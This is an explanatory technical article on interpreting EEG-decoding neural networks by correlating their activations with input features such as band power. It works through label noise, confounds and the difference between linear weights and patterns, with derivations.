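# Correlating a neural network's activations with input features: what it reveals about a trained model

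## Three correlations and the questions they answer

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Reading the weights of a trained network seldom reveals much about what it has learned from its data. One way to find out is to correlate the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input, with an input feature, a property that researchers already understand and that a fixed rule computes from the input. Researchers compute the feature's value for every example and check whether the activations rise and fall with it.

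Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization*, named the results "input-feature unit-output correlation maps" and applied the method to networks that infer a person's movement from recorded brain activity. Other researchers were slow to adopt it. A 2019 survey of the field, *Deep learning-based electroencephalography analysis*, cited one study for these maps and five for a companion method that alters the input and measures the network's response.

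Neuroscientists have used a similar method since the 1960s. They present a neuron with a randomly varying stimulus, note each moment it fires, and average the stretches of stimulus that came just before. This average is an unbiased estimate of what the neuron responds to, because the experimenter can randomize the stimulus so that no part of it correlates with any other. In recorded brain signals, the features are already correlated, so a unit in a network trained on them may correlate with one feature only because it responds to another. Most of the method's difficulties come from these correlations between features.

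### Brain signals and movement

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode records a voltage over time, so a recording is a table with one row per electrode and one column per time point. The signal is noisy, and sources unrelated to the task often affect it more strongly than the sources a researcher cares about.

Much of the usable information about movement lies in band power, the strength of the signal's oscillations within a frequency range. To measure it, researchers isolate the range, trace the height of the oscillations with a smooth curve called the envelope, and square it. Schirrmeister and colleagues (2017) looked mainly at the alpha band (7–13 Hz, or cycles per second), the beta band (13–31 Hz) and a high part of the gamma band (71–91 Hz). These boundaries are conventions that vary between papers. *EEG-Xplain*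 (2026), a toolkit for explaining EEG networks, defines gamma as 30–45 Hz.

When a person moves a hand, alpha and beta power falls over the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The fall is strongest on the side opposite the hand, and *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Edelman, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a reliable effect. According to *MIRepNet* (2025), imagining a left-hand movement also lowers power over the right hemisphere, and the reverse holds for the right hand. High gamma power typically rises during actual movement. Researchers therefore know beforehand which features a good movement classifier could use, which makes EEG convenient for testing the method.

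### A small network, step by step

The running example is the shallow ConvNet, the simplest network in the 2017 study. It is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small set of weights, a convolutional filter, at every time point. It assigns each trial of about four seconds to one of four classes: left hand, right hand, feet or rest. *Neural Network Architectures for EEG-Decoding*, a chapter of Schirrmeister's later thesis, divides the computation into four steps.

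1. Each convolutional filter slides along the signal of each electrode. At every position the network multiplies the voltages by the filter's weights and adds up the products.
2. The network forms weighted sums of these results across electrodes.
3. It squares the sums, averages them over neighbouring time points and takes the logarithm.
4. A last layer combines the averages into one number per class, and a standard formula turns the four numbers into probabilities.

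Each computing element in the network is a unit, and the number it produces for a given input is its activation. The network's output is the set of numbers for the four classes. During training, an algorithm adjusts all the weights together so that the network gives high probability to each trial's label, the class the experimenters recorded for it.

In selfeeg's *ShallowNetEncoder*, a reimplementation of the network's first three steps, the default is 40 convolutional filters, each 25 time points long, with averaging over 75 points. At 250 readings a second, the rate in the 2017 study, 25 points last a tenth of a second, which is one full cycle of a 10 Hz alpha wave. Suppose training gives one filter the shape of such a wave. Its output is then large and positive when the brain's alpha rhythm is in step with the filter, and large and negative when the rhythm is half a cycle off. Squaring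 removes the sign, averaging gives the mean strength, and the resulting activation follows the logarithm of alpha power. But the design does not force any filter to settle on 10 Hz, so we have to measure whether one did. Measurement is even more necessary in a network with many layers, where a weight in a late layer multiplies the results of all the earlier ones.

A unit's receptive field is the stretch of input that can affect its activation. For a unit in the first step, this is 25 readings from one electrode; after the weighted sums, it is the same 25 readings from all electrodes. A unit that averages 75 neighbouring positions draws on 75 + 25 − 1 = 99 readings, or about 0.4 seconds. It therefore makes sense to compare its activation with band power over the same 0.4 seconds, because power over the whole trial would include signal that can't affect the unit.

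### Pearson correlation

The usual measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together is the Pearson correlation coefficient. For *n* examples, with feature values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})(a_i - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - \bar{a})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{a}$ are the averages. A product in the numerator is positive when feature and activation lie on the same side of their averages, and negative when they lie on opposite sides. The denominator scales the result to between −1 and 1. Suppose alpha power in five trials is 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and a unit's activations are 9, 7, 6, 2 and 1. The numerator is −42, the denominator about 42.9, and *r* about −0.98: the unit is most active when alpha power is low. Multiplying all the activations by ten, or adding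 a constant to them, would leave *r* unchanged. That is useful here, since activations have no natural scale.

The coefficient measures only straight-line relations. If the same five trials had produced activations of 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16, *r* would be exactly zero, although alpha power would completely determine the activation. In EEG, an oscillating voltage spends as much time above zero as below it, so a unit that computes the voltage's power can correlate very strongly with the squared envelope but hardly at all with the voltage itself. A correlation near zero may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong form of the feature.

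*r* also doesn't indicate which quantity influences the other, since swapping them gives the same number. A confound, a third variable that influences both, can produce a high *r* even when neither affects the other.

### The label, the activation and the network output

An input feature can go into this formula with three different partners.

The feature-label correlation pairs the input feature with the label and involves no network. Schirrmeister and colleagues coded each class as 1 during its own trials and 0 during all others, then correlated that series with band power at every electrode. *Decoding Movement-Related Brain Activity*, another chapter of the thesis, reports that, as expected, alpha power was lower for the hand classes over the hand areas on both sides of the head, more so opposite the moving hand, and lower for the feet class near the top of the head, where the foot area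 lies. Gamma power was higher in similar places. These correlations show which features of the data vary with the label, regardless of how well any classifier performs.

The feature-activation correlation is computed between an input feature and a hidden activation, and it shows how closely the network's internal state tracks that feature. The formula doesn't use the label, though the label has usually shaped the weights through training. Either this correlation or the one between feature and label can be strong while the other is weak. Alpha power might separate the classes well while no unit follows it, because the network learned to classify from something else. Or many units might follow a feature that has little to do with the classes. Schirrmeister and colleagues say they developed their methods partly to verify that networks use actual brain signals. Signals from eye movements also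 reach the scalp electrodes, mostly at low frequencies, and can differ between classes. Good accuracy alone would not reveal that a classifier had learned to rely on them.

Researchers still make this kind of comparison. In *Spatiotemporal Convolutions on EEG signal*, Dixen, Heinrich and Burelli (2026) used networks much like the shallow ConvNet to see whether merging the first two steps into one changed what the networks learned. They recorded activations after the averaging step and compared them with power in five narrow bands between 8 and 32 Hz. They found no difference in which bands mattered, even though the merged and unmerged networks arranged their activations very differently overall.

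The remaining correlation is between input features and the network's output, and it shows which features vary with the network's decision. Training pushes the output and the label together, but they still differ. The deep ConvNet, a larger network from the 2017 study, reached a mean accuracy of 84.0%, so it chose a class other than the recorded one in roughly one trial out of six. Even on correctly classified trials, the output can take a range of values, while the label is all or nothing. Two left-hand trials have the same label, but the network may give one a far higher number than the other. A feature can account for some of that difference, which is absent from the labels.

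### What "important to the network" can mean

Papers often report that "the units correlate with alpha power" and then conclude that "alpha power is important to the network". The second statement can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

A network represents a feature in the weakest sense if the feature can be read from its activations. A strong correlation between the feature and an activation is enough to show this, as is a successful probe, a simple model trained to predict the feature from many activations at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that later steps never use.

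A stronger claim is that training made the feature more readable. A correlation in the trained network is not enough to show this, because part of it can come from the network's design. In the shallow ConvNet, for example, the third step squares and averages the convolutional filters' outputs, so the activations will follow power at some frequencies even if the filters have random weights. Schirrmeister and colleagues therefore measured the same correlations in a network with random weights and looked at the difference between the two networks.

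A network uses a feature in the strongest sense if changing the feature changes the decision. None of the three correlations can show this, not even the one with the network's output. Hand movement lowers alpha and beta power together, so a network that relied on beta power alone would still produce outputs that correlate with alpha power. Separating the two requires changing one while keeping the other fixed. *EEG-Xplain* does this by removing one band at one electrode from a copy of the signal, then estimating how much of the network's output depends on the missing part. The second method of Schirrmeister and colleagues makes small random changes to the strength of each frequency and correlates them with the changes in the output.

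*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) compares the weakest sense of correlation, that a feature can be read from the activations, with something close to the strongest, that the network uses the feature. The study covered three large EEG networks pretrained on unlabelled recordings, five clinical tasks such as sleep staging and seizure detection, and 63 standard features, for a total of 945 combinations. A linear probe could read the feature from the activations in 847 of them. The researchers then removed the activation directions that covaried with the feature and ran the rest of the network unchanged. They counted the feature as used if performance dropped reliably and by more than it did after removing random directions, which happened in 648 combinations. In the other 199 readable cases, the test found no sign that the network used the feature.

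The networks therefore usually used the EEG features that could be read from their activations. The figure of 648 may be too high, because features of the same signal covary, and deleting the directions tied to alpha power probably also removes some beta power. The intervention also changed the networks' activations, not the brain signal itself, so it does not directly show what would happen if that signal were different.

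A weak correlation between a unit and a feature is also poor evidence that the unit does not matter to the decision. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the activations at those positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

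## Why activations can show what noisy labels hide

The movement labels for brain signals are often inaccurate. In a cued experiment, a trial is labeled "left hand" if the cue was for that hand, even if the participant moved late, moved weakly or missed the cue. If the labels were accurate, a researcher could find which features of the signal accompany a movement by correlating band power with the labels, without using a network.

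Activations might follow the actual movement more closely than noisy labels do. Random errors in the labels weaken every correlation with the labels. A network can't predict errors that are unrelated to the signal, so when it trains on many trials, it learns what trials with similar signals have in common. Schirrmeister and colleagues introduced their maps for a different purpose, to see whether a network had learned features already known to distinguish the classes. The argument about labels has to be pieced together from separate results in statistics and machine learning, and some of its steps are much better supported than others.

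### How random errors weaken a correlation

In a hypothetical experiment, participants squeeze one hand with varying force while an observer rates each squeeze. The actual force is $s$, an input feature such as the fall in alpha power is $x$, and the observer's rating is $y = s + e$, where we assume the error $e$ is uncorrelated with both $s$ and $x$.

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. The error adds nothing to the covariance of $x$ and $y$, because its positive and negative contributions cancel. But it does make the ratings more variable, and their standard deviation $\sigma_y$ appears in the denominator of the correlation:

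$$r_{xy} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,s)}{\sigma_x \sigma_y} = r_{xs}\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_y} = r_{xs}\, r_{sy}$$

The last step holds because the covariance of $s$ and $y$ is the variance of $s$, which makes $r_{sy}$ equal to $\sigma_s/\sigma_y$. So the feature-label correlation $r_{xy}$ is the correlation we want, $r_{xs}$, multiplied by the correlation between the label and the truth. Statisticians call this attenuation. Collecting more trials makes the estimate of $r_{xy}$ more precise but does not bring it closer to $r_{xs}$.

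Dividing by $r_{sy}$ would undo the loss, but its value is unknown. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives Spearman's solution, which is to measure everything twice and estimate the reliability of the measurements from how well the repeats agree. Most EEG trials, however, have only one label. Even with repeats, the correction is erratic. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* obtained corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1.

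However, attenuation shrinks the correlations of all features by the same factor, so a feature that correlates twice as strongly with the force as another also correlates twice as strongly with the ratings. Attenuation mainly does harm by making weak correlations hard to distinguish from chance.

### What a coarse label costs

Suppose the observer now records only whether each squeeze was "strong" or "weak". To calculate the cost, assume that the ratings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), rescale them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and call them $z$. Let $b$ be 1 for ratings above the median and 0 for the rest. The covariance of the two is

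$$\mathrm{Cov}(z,b) = \int_0^\infty z\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z^2/2}\,dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399$$

Since $b$ is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, its standard deviation is ½. Dividing by that gives

$$r_{zb} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2\pi}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80$$

If the feature and the ratings are jointly normal, the split multiplies their correlation by the same 0.80. Uneven splits reduce it more. In *The Cost of Dichotomization*, Cohen (1983) gives a factor of 0.76 for a cut half a standard deviation from the mean and 0.66 for a cut one standard deviation away. He stresses that this loss is separate from attenuation by random error, so both lower the correlation when a label is noisy and coarse. He also warns that the factors depend on the normal distribution and may be 1% to 15% higher in real data.

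The calculation applies to labels that divide a graded state, such as "strong" and "weak" or "alert" and "drowsy". Left-hand and right-hand movements don't lie on a single scale, so the factor of 0.80 doesn't apply to labelling them as separate classes.

### When an activation does better than the label

Suppose the actual force correlates at 0.60 with the fall in alpha power and at 0.50 with the ratings. The fall in alpha power then correlates with the ratings at 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, and with the split ratings at 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. By Cohen's sample-size figures, a study needs about 84 trials before the split and 133 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

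We can now replace the label with a unit's activation, assuming for now that the activation's errors, like the observer's, are unrelated to the feature. If the activation correlates with the force at $q$, it correlates with the feature at $0.60q$. This exceeds 0.24 whenever $q$ is above 0.40. The 0.60 cancels out, so the threshold is the same for every feature.

| Quantity | Correlation with actual force | Correlation with fall in alpha power |
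|---|---|---|
| Actual force | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Rating | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Rating split at the median | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Activation of a unit that follows force poorly | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Activation of a unit that follows force well | 0.70 | 0.42 |

A threshold of 0.40 looks easy to reach, but the assumption behind it is doubtful. The observer's slips arise outside the brain signal, so it is reasonable to treat them as unrelated to alpha power. The network computes its activation from the same signal that yields the feature. Alpha power also varies for reasons unrelated to grip, and a unit that follows alpha power will follow those variations too. When the two share errors, the correlation becomes

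$$r_{xa} = r_{xs}\,r_{as} + r_{xa\cdot s}\sqrt{1-r_{xs}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{as}^2}$$

where $a$ is the activation and $r_{xa\cdot s}$ is the correlation between the parts of $x$ and $a$ that the force does not account for. Take a unit that computes the fall in alpha power exactly. It correlates with the force at 0.60, just as the feature does, so the first term is 0.36. The shared errors add 0.64, and the total is 1.00. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* makes the same point about measurement in general: errors can inflate a correlation as well as deflate it.

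A feature-activation correlation can be much larger than the feature-label correlation without being a better estimate of the 0.60 the researcher wants. It measures how closely the unit tracks the feature. Whether the feature tracks the force is a separate question, and the answer still depends on what the network learned from the labels.

### Why training averages out random errors

Suppose the same input appeared *n* times in the training data, with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ that differ because of random errors. The network has to give the same output $c$ each time. If training minimizes the squared error, the sum of $(y_i - c)^2$, the best choice of $c$ is the average of the labels. More generally, the expected squared error for a given input is

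$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-c)^2 \mid \text{input}\big] = \mathrm{Var}(y \mid \text{input}) + \big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \text{input}] - c\big)^2$$

No output can reduce the first term, which is the noise. The second is zero when the output equals the expected label.

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy instead, which penalizes a network for giving low probability to the recorded class. If a fraction $q$ of the trials with a certain input belong to a class, and the network gives that class probability $p$, the average penalty is $-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = q$. Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, proved that under either measure the outputs estimate the probability of each class given the input. They note that the quality of the estimate depends on the network's complexity, the amount of training data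 and how representative the data are.

Real inputs almost never repeat exactly, so the network has to average over similar ones. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2019), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, studied a network that aligns satellite images with maps of buildings. They trained it on badly aligned examples, used it to realign them, and did this three times. The median error, measured against careful manual alignments, fell from 18 pixels to 3.5. Adding more noise to the original alignments and retraining gave about the same result. Their explanation is that *n* similar examples with independent errors reduce the error by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. An example with few similar neighbours benefits little, because the network can memorize its label without disturbing its outputs for other inputs.

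The errors also have to average to zero for each input, meaning that the average noisy target must equal the clean one. *Noise2Noise* (2018) relied on this condition to train image-restoration networks with noisy images as targets, and *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training* (2025) restates it.

Wrong class labels break that condition, but random errors do little harm to correlations with the network's outputs. With two classes coded 0 and 1, let $p$ be the true probability of class 1 for some input, and let a fraction $f$ of the labels flip at random. The expected label is then $f + (1-2f)p$. When a fifth of the labels flip, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.26. A network that learns these expected labels has outputs that are closer together but still a linear function of $p$, so Pearson's *r* between a feature and the outputs doesn't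 change. If the classes are equally common, the same flips cut every correlation between a feature and the labels by 40%. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below $(K-1)/K$ for $K$ classes, or 75% for four classes. The result requires all wrong classes to be equally likely, so that the correct label stays more common than any single wrong one.

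There is a catch. If an output $f(\text{input})$ equals the expected label exactly, the difference between it and the recorded label averages to zero at every input. Its covariance with any input feature is therefore the same as the label's, and

$$r_{xf} = r_{xy}\,\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_f}$$

An ideal network's output varies less than the label, so its correlations with the features are all stronger than the label's by the same factor. A map of these correlations is therefore a stronger copy of the feature-label map, with the features in the same order. The same is true for a linear model. Researchers can also run a trained network on unlabeled recordings, which may help them measure weak correlations, but adding recordings won't remove mistakes the network made in training. They have to look at the hidden units to learn something the labels don't already show.

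### What noisy labels do to hidden units

The proofs about expected labels apply to the network's output. Training sets no target for hidden units, so whether label noise averages out in their activations has to be tested empirically. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, replaced varying shares of the training labels with random ones. They checked whether images that lie close together in one network's activations also lie close together in another's. In large networks, moderate noise left the hidden layers almost as informative as clean labels did, but the layer just before the class probabilities lost much more information. This is a reason to correlate features with hidden activations rather than the output when the labels are poor.

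Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found something similar in networks that had memorized shuffled labels. The hidden layers held enough information to classify new images much better than the networks did. In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), they replaced each network's final weights with one direction per class, calculated from the hidden activations and the same corrupted labels. In most cases, this improved accuracy on new images without further training.

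ResNet-18, the most modern design they tested, was an exception, and the new weights sometimes made it worse. Some of the information was there before training. Probes could classify images at well above chance from the activations of networks with random weights, and for some early layers of ResNet-18, they were more accurate with random weights than at any point in training on heavily corrupted labels. So informative hidden activations do not prove that training filtered out the noise. Umar and colleagues found that training on entirely random labels left hidden layers less informative than they were with random weights.

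### Networks that memorize their labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a network on images of handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The network still classified more than 90% of new digits correctly. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, about 11 of every 101 labels are correct and about 10 are for each wrong digit. This small margin is enough if there are many examples, and the researchers needed larger datasets as the noise grew.

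Large networks can also memorize wrong labels one by one, and then the averaging fails. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) followed this process in a network trained on digits with 40% of the labels changed to random wrong classes. After five passes through the data, the network gave the true class for 96% of the mislabelled images. After 200 passes, it gave the wrong recorded label for 98% of them, and its accuracy on new images had fallen from a peak of 96.5% to 65.9%.

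Stopping early would have avoided most of the damage in that experiment, but networks do not always fit the correct labels first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on arithmetic tasks, using the whole dataset for each weight update, and the networks fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones. A small network trained on digits in the same way showed a similar order. Researchers who rely on early stopping therefore need to check that it works for their own network.

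Researchers should also compute the correlations on examples outside the training set. A network that has memorized every label reproduces the labels of its training examples, errors included, so those errors again attenuate the correlations between features and outputs. On new examples, it can't reproduce errors in labels it never saw. Its outputs may still be poor, as the drop to 65.9% shows, but researchers can measure how poor they are.

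### Systematic errors and confounds

More data average out random label errors, but a network learns systematic ones. Baygorrea and Gomes also ran a version in which 40% of the labels were replaced with the next digit, so a mislabelled 3 was always labelled "4". After one pass, the network classified about a fifth of the images as the next digit, whether or not they were mislabelled. In EEG, if 40% of left-hand trials were labelled "feet", the average label for a left-hand signal would be partly "feet", so the network's output for feet would correlate with features of left-hand movement.

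In the most extreme test, every training label was wrong. The network's accuracy on new digits was 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned to avoid the correct answer. For example, no image of a 3 was labeled "3" in training, so the network learned not to give that answer for 3s. Its outputs still contained information about the true digits, but a feature typical of 3s would correlate negatively with the output for "3".

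Label errors can also depend on the feature. If tired participants miss more cues and also have higher alpha power, trials with high alpha power will have less accurate labels. The errors no longer average to zero for a given input, so the network also learns the pattern in the errors.

The case for activations is weakest when the data contain a confound. Suppose participants look to the left in 90% of left-hand trials and in 10% of right-hand trials. A network that detected only the eye movement would be right 90% of the time. Its output would correlate perfectly with eye movement, while the labels would correlate with it at 0.80 if the two classes were equally common. The perfect correlation correctly describes the network, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it as evidence of how the brain controls the hand. The problem is easier to notice in the labels than in the activations,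 because the labels don't match the eye movement in one trial out of ten.

We also can't expect a network to miss a confound by luck. A confound of a feature-label correlation influences the feature by definition, and the feature comes from the input, so the confound always leaves some trace there that a network can learn. An influence on the labels that leaves no trace in the input would average out, but it would be ordinary noise. Units can even follow features that are uncorrelated with the label, since *Feature contamination* (2024) reports that networks learn these too.

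A correlation map can expose a confound that the researcher already suspects. If units' activations correlate strongly with an eye-movement feature, the researcher has reason to repeat the experiment with eye movements equally common in left-hand and right-hand trials, so that a network trained on the new data could no longer distinguish the two by eye movement alone.

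## What the linear case proves about weights, patterns and use

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. It is the simplest neural network, a single unit with no nonlinear function applied to the sum, so we can calculate exactly what a correlation between a feature and the model's output means. If we can't infer something from the correlation in a linear model, we can't infer it in general for deeper networks.

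When a linear model's inputs are themselves features, such as band power at two electrodes, a large weight does not necessarily mean that the feature carries information about the label. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, $x_1 = s + d$, and a second channel records only the disturbance, $x_2 = d$. The best weights are 1 and −1, because $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so the two weights are equally large even though the second channel contains nothing about the signal. Statisticians call an input a suppressor if it has no information about the label but a model can use it to cancel noise in another input.

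### From weights to patterns

A weight vector says how to combine the inputs into an output. A pattern describes the opposite direction, from the output back to the inputs, and says how strongly the output is present in each of them. For a model with outputs $\hat{s} = W^\top x$, where all quantities have a mean of zero, Haufe and colleagues write the inputs as

$$x = A\hat{s} + \varepsilon$$

The columns of $A$ are the patterns, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the inputs that does not correlate with the outputs. Their theorem is that only one $A$ meets this condition:

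$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ is that of the outputs. To derive the formula, we multiply both sides of the first equation by $\hat{s}^\top$ and average over examples. The left side becomes the average of $x x^\top W$, which is $\Sigma_x W$. The right side becomes $A\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$, because the term with $\varepsilon$ averages to zero. Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ gives the result, if no output is a linear combination of the others.

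With a single output, the formula reduces to a covariance:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\sigma_{\hat{s}}^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat{s})}{\sigma_{\hat{s}}^2}, \qquad r_{x_j\hat{s}} = a_j\,\frac{\sigma_{\hat{s}}}{\sigma_{x_j}}$$

Correlating features with a linear unit's activation gives the unit's pattern rather than its weights, with each entry of the pattern rescaled by that feature's standard deviation. The pattern and the weights are proportional only if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. EEG channels are neither, since every electrode picks up many of the same sources.

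### Two channels worked in full

The second example of Haufe and colleagues is less tidy. Trials belong to two equally common classes, labelled 1 and −1. The channel means are (1.5, 0) in one class and (−1.5, 0) in the other. Within each class, the channels vary around those means with the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

Channel 2 has the same distribution in both classes, so on its own it is useless for telling them apart. The best possible classifier for such data is linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the inverse of this matrix by the difference between the class means:

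$$w \propto \frac{1}{0.063}\begin{pmatrix} 0.15 & 0.30 \\ 0.30 & 1.02 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The useless channel gets twice the weight of the useful one. Dividing the channels' covariance, −0.30, by channel 2's variance, 0.15, gives −2, so when channel 2 is 1 above its mean, channel 1 is on average 2 below the mean for its class. Adding twice channel 2 to channel 1 cancels that drop. The noise variance falls from 1.02 in channel 1 alone to 0.42 in the output, and accuracy rises from 93% to 99%.

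For the correlations we need the variance over both classes together. The distance between the class means adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of channel 1, which makes it 3.27. With the output $\hat{s} = x_1 + 2x_2$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s}) = 3.27 - 4(0.30) + 4(0.15) = 2.67$$
$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,\hat{s}) = 3.27 - 2(0.30) = 2.67$$
$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_2,\hat{s}) = -0.30 + 2(0.15) = 0$$

The pattern is therefore (1, 0), although the weights are (1, 2). Channel 1 correlates with the output at $2.67/\sqrt{3.27 \times 2.67} \approx 0.90$, and channel 2 at exactly 0. The correlations with the label are $1.5/\sqrt{3.27} \approx 0.83$ and 0. (Haufe and colleagues report 0.04 for channel 2, a chance deviation in their sample.)

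### Why the labels give the same map

The output correlates with the label at $1.5/\sqrt{2.67} \approx 0.92$, and 0.83 divided by 0.92 is 0.90. This is no accident of the chosen numbers. Least-squares fitting picks the weights that minimize the average of $(y - \hat{s})^2$, where $y$ is the label. At that minimum, the residual $y - \hat{s}$ can't correlate with any input, because otherwise a small change to that input's weight would reduce the error further. Each input therefore has the same covariance with the output as with the label. The output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it doesn't correlate with the residual either, which makes $r_{y\hat{s}}$ equal to $\sigma_{\hat{s}}/\sigma_y$. Together these give

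$$r_{x_j\hat{s}} = \frac{r_{x_j y}}{r_{y\hat{s}}}$$

Linear discriminant analysis gives the same weights as least squares, up to scale, so the identity covers the example. The same rule holds for an ideal network, but a linear model doesn't have to be ideal. The identity holds exactly on the data used to fit the model, even if the model completely misdescribes the relation between inputs and labels.

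Haufe and colleagues concede that although least-squares decoding predicts the label better than any single channel does, its pattern is no more informative than checking each channel against the label separately.

Dividing by $r_{y\hat{s}}$ also magnifies chance correlations. Suppose the labels are random, and a researcher fits 40 uncorrelated features to 1,000 trials. A typical feature will correlate with the labels at about 0.03 by chance. The fitted output will correlate with them at about 0.20, so a typical feature will correlate with the output at about 0.16. With 1,000 trials, correlations above about 0.06 normally count as significant at the 5% level, so most of the features would pass even though the labels are random.

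### A zero for a channel the model relies on

Channel 2 affects the output, even though its correlation with the output is the same as that of a pure noise channel the model ignores. Raising channel 2 by 1 in a recorded trial raises the output by 2, while raising channel 1 by 1 raises it by only 1. The order reverses when each channel changes by one standard deviation, because channel 2 varies less. The output then moves by 0.77 for channel 2 and 1.81 for channel 1. Replacing channel 2 with its mean in every trial lowers accuracy from 99% to 93%. Shuffling it across trials lowers accuracy to 88%, because the model then adds unrelated noise where it used to cancel noise.

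The map shows where the signal is expressed but misses a suppressor that the model depends on. Whether a researcher needs to know where the signal is expressed or what the model depends on varies with the purpose. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon, who must know where in the brain a function originates, with the builder of a brain-computer interface, who wants the most accurate reading of a patient's intention. The surgeon needs the pattern. The builder would make a serious mistake if they left channel 2's electrode off the cap because its entry in the map was zero.

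Haufe, Wilming and colleagues point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) that "changing channel 2" is ambiguous. In the heartbeat example, a stronger heartbeat changes both channels equally, so their difference, and therefore the output, stays the same. The output changes only if someone edits the recorded value of channel 2 and leaves channel 1 alone. They argue that such cases call into question the notion of a model "using a feature". It seems more accurate to distinguish two notions of use. The zero correlation describes what happens when the heartbeat varies naturally, and the weight of −1 describes what happens when channel 2 fails or an experimenter alters it.

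### What can break the equivalence

The two maps are identical only if the model is linear, it is fitted by least squares with no penalty, and the researcher looks only at its output on the data used for fitting. Trained networks usually violate several of these conditions, and each violation can make the network's map differ from the label's.

The effect of regularization is the easiest to calculate. Ridge regression penalizes large weights by adding $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error. In the two-channel example, $\lambda = 0.15$ makes the weights equal, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, the weight on channel 2 becomes negligible compared with the weight on channel 1.

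| Penalty | Relative weights | Output's correlation with channel 1 | Output's correlation with channel 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 0.90 | 0 | 99% |
| $\lambda = 0.15$ | (1, 1) | 0.98 | −0.23 | 98% |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 1.00 | −0.43 | 93% |

The output's correlation with channel 2 is zero when the model depends on that channel most, and strongest when the model ignores it. In the last row, the output is channel 1 alone, which correlates with channel 2 because the two share noise. So neither a zero nor a large value in the map is evidence about whether the model uses a channel.

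Nonlinearity matters because the residual is guaranteed to be uncorrelated only with the model's inputs. A model that is linear in the voltages can leave a residual that correlates with their band power. In a deep classifier, only the last layer is a linear model of this kind, and its inputs are the last hidden activations. If training fully minimizes cross-entropy without a penalty, the errors in the class probabilities don't correlate with those activations, but they can still correlate with alpha power at an electrode. If a network doesn't use alpha power, its output map can therefore differ from the label map at that electrode, and we can learn something about the network from the difference.

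Suppose the two-channel model had a hidden layer of two linear units, each copying one channel, and the output added the first to twice the second. The output would be the same as before, but the second hidden unit would correlate with channel 2 at 1.00. A map of hidden activations can therefore show a suppressor that is missing from the output map, though it wouldn't show what the unit is for. The map also isn't unique, because hidden units have no target of their own. Hidden units computing $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_2$ could produce the same output if the output simply added them, and the first would correlate with channel 2 at −0.23.

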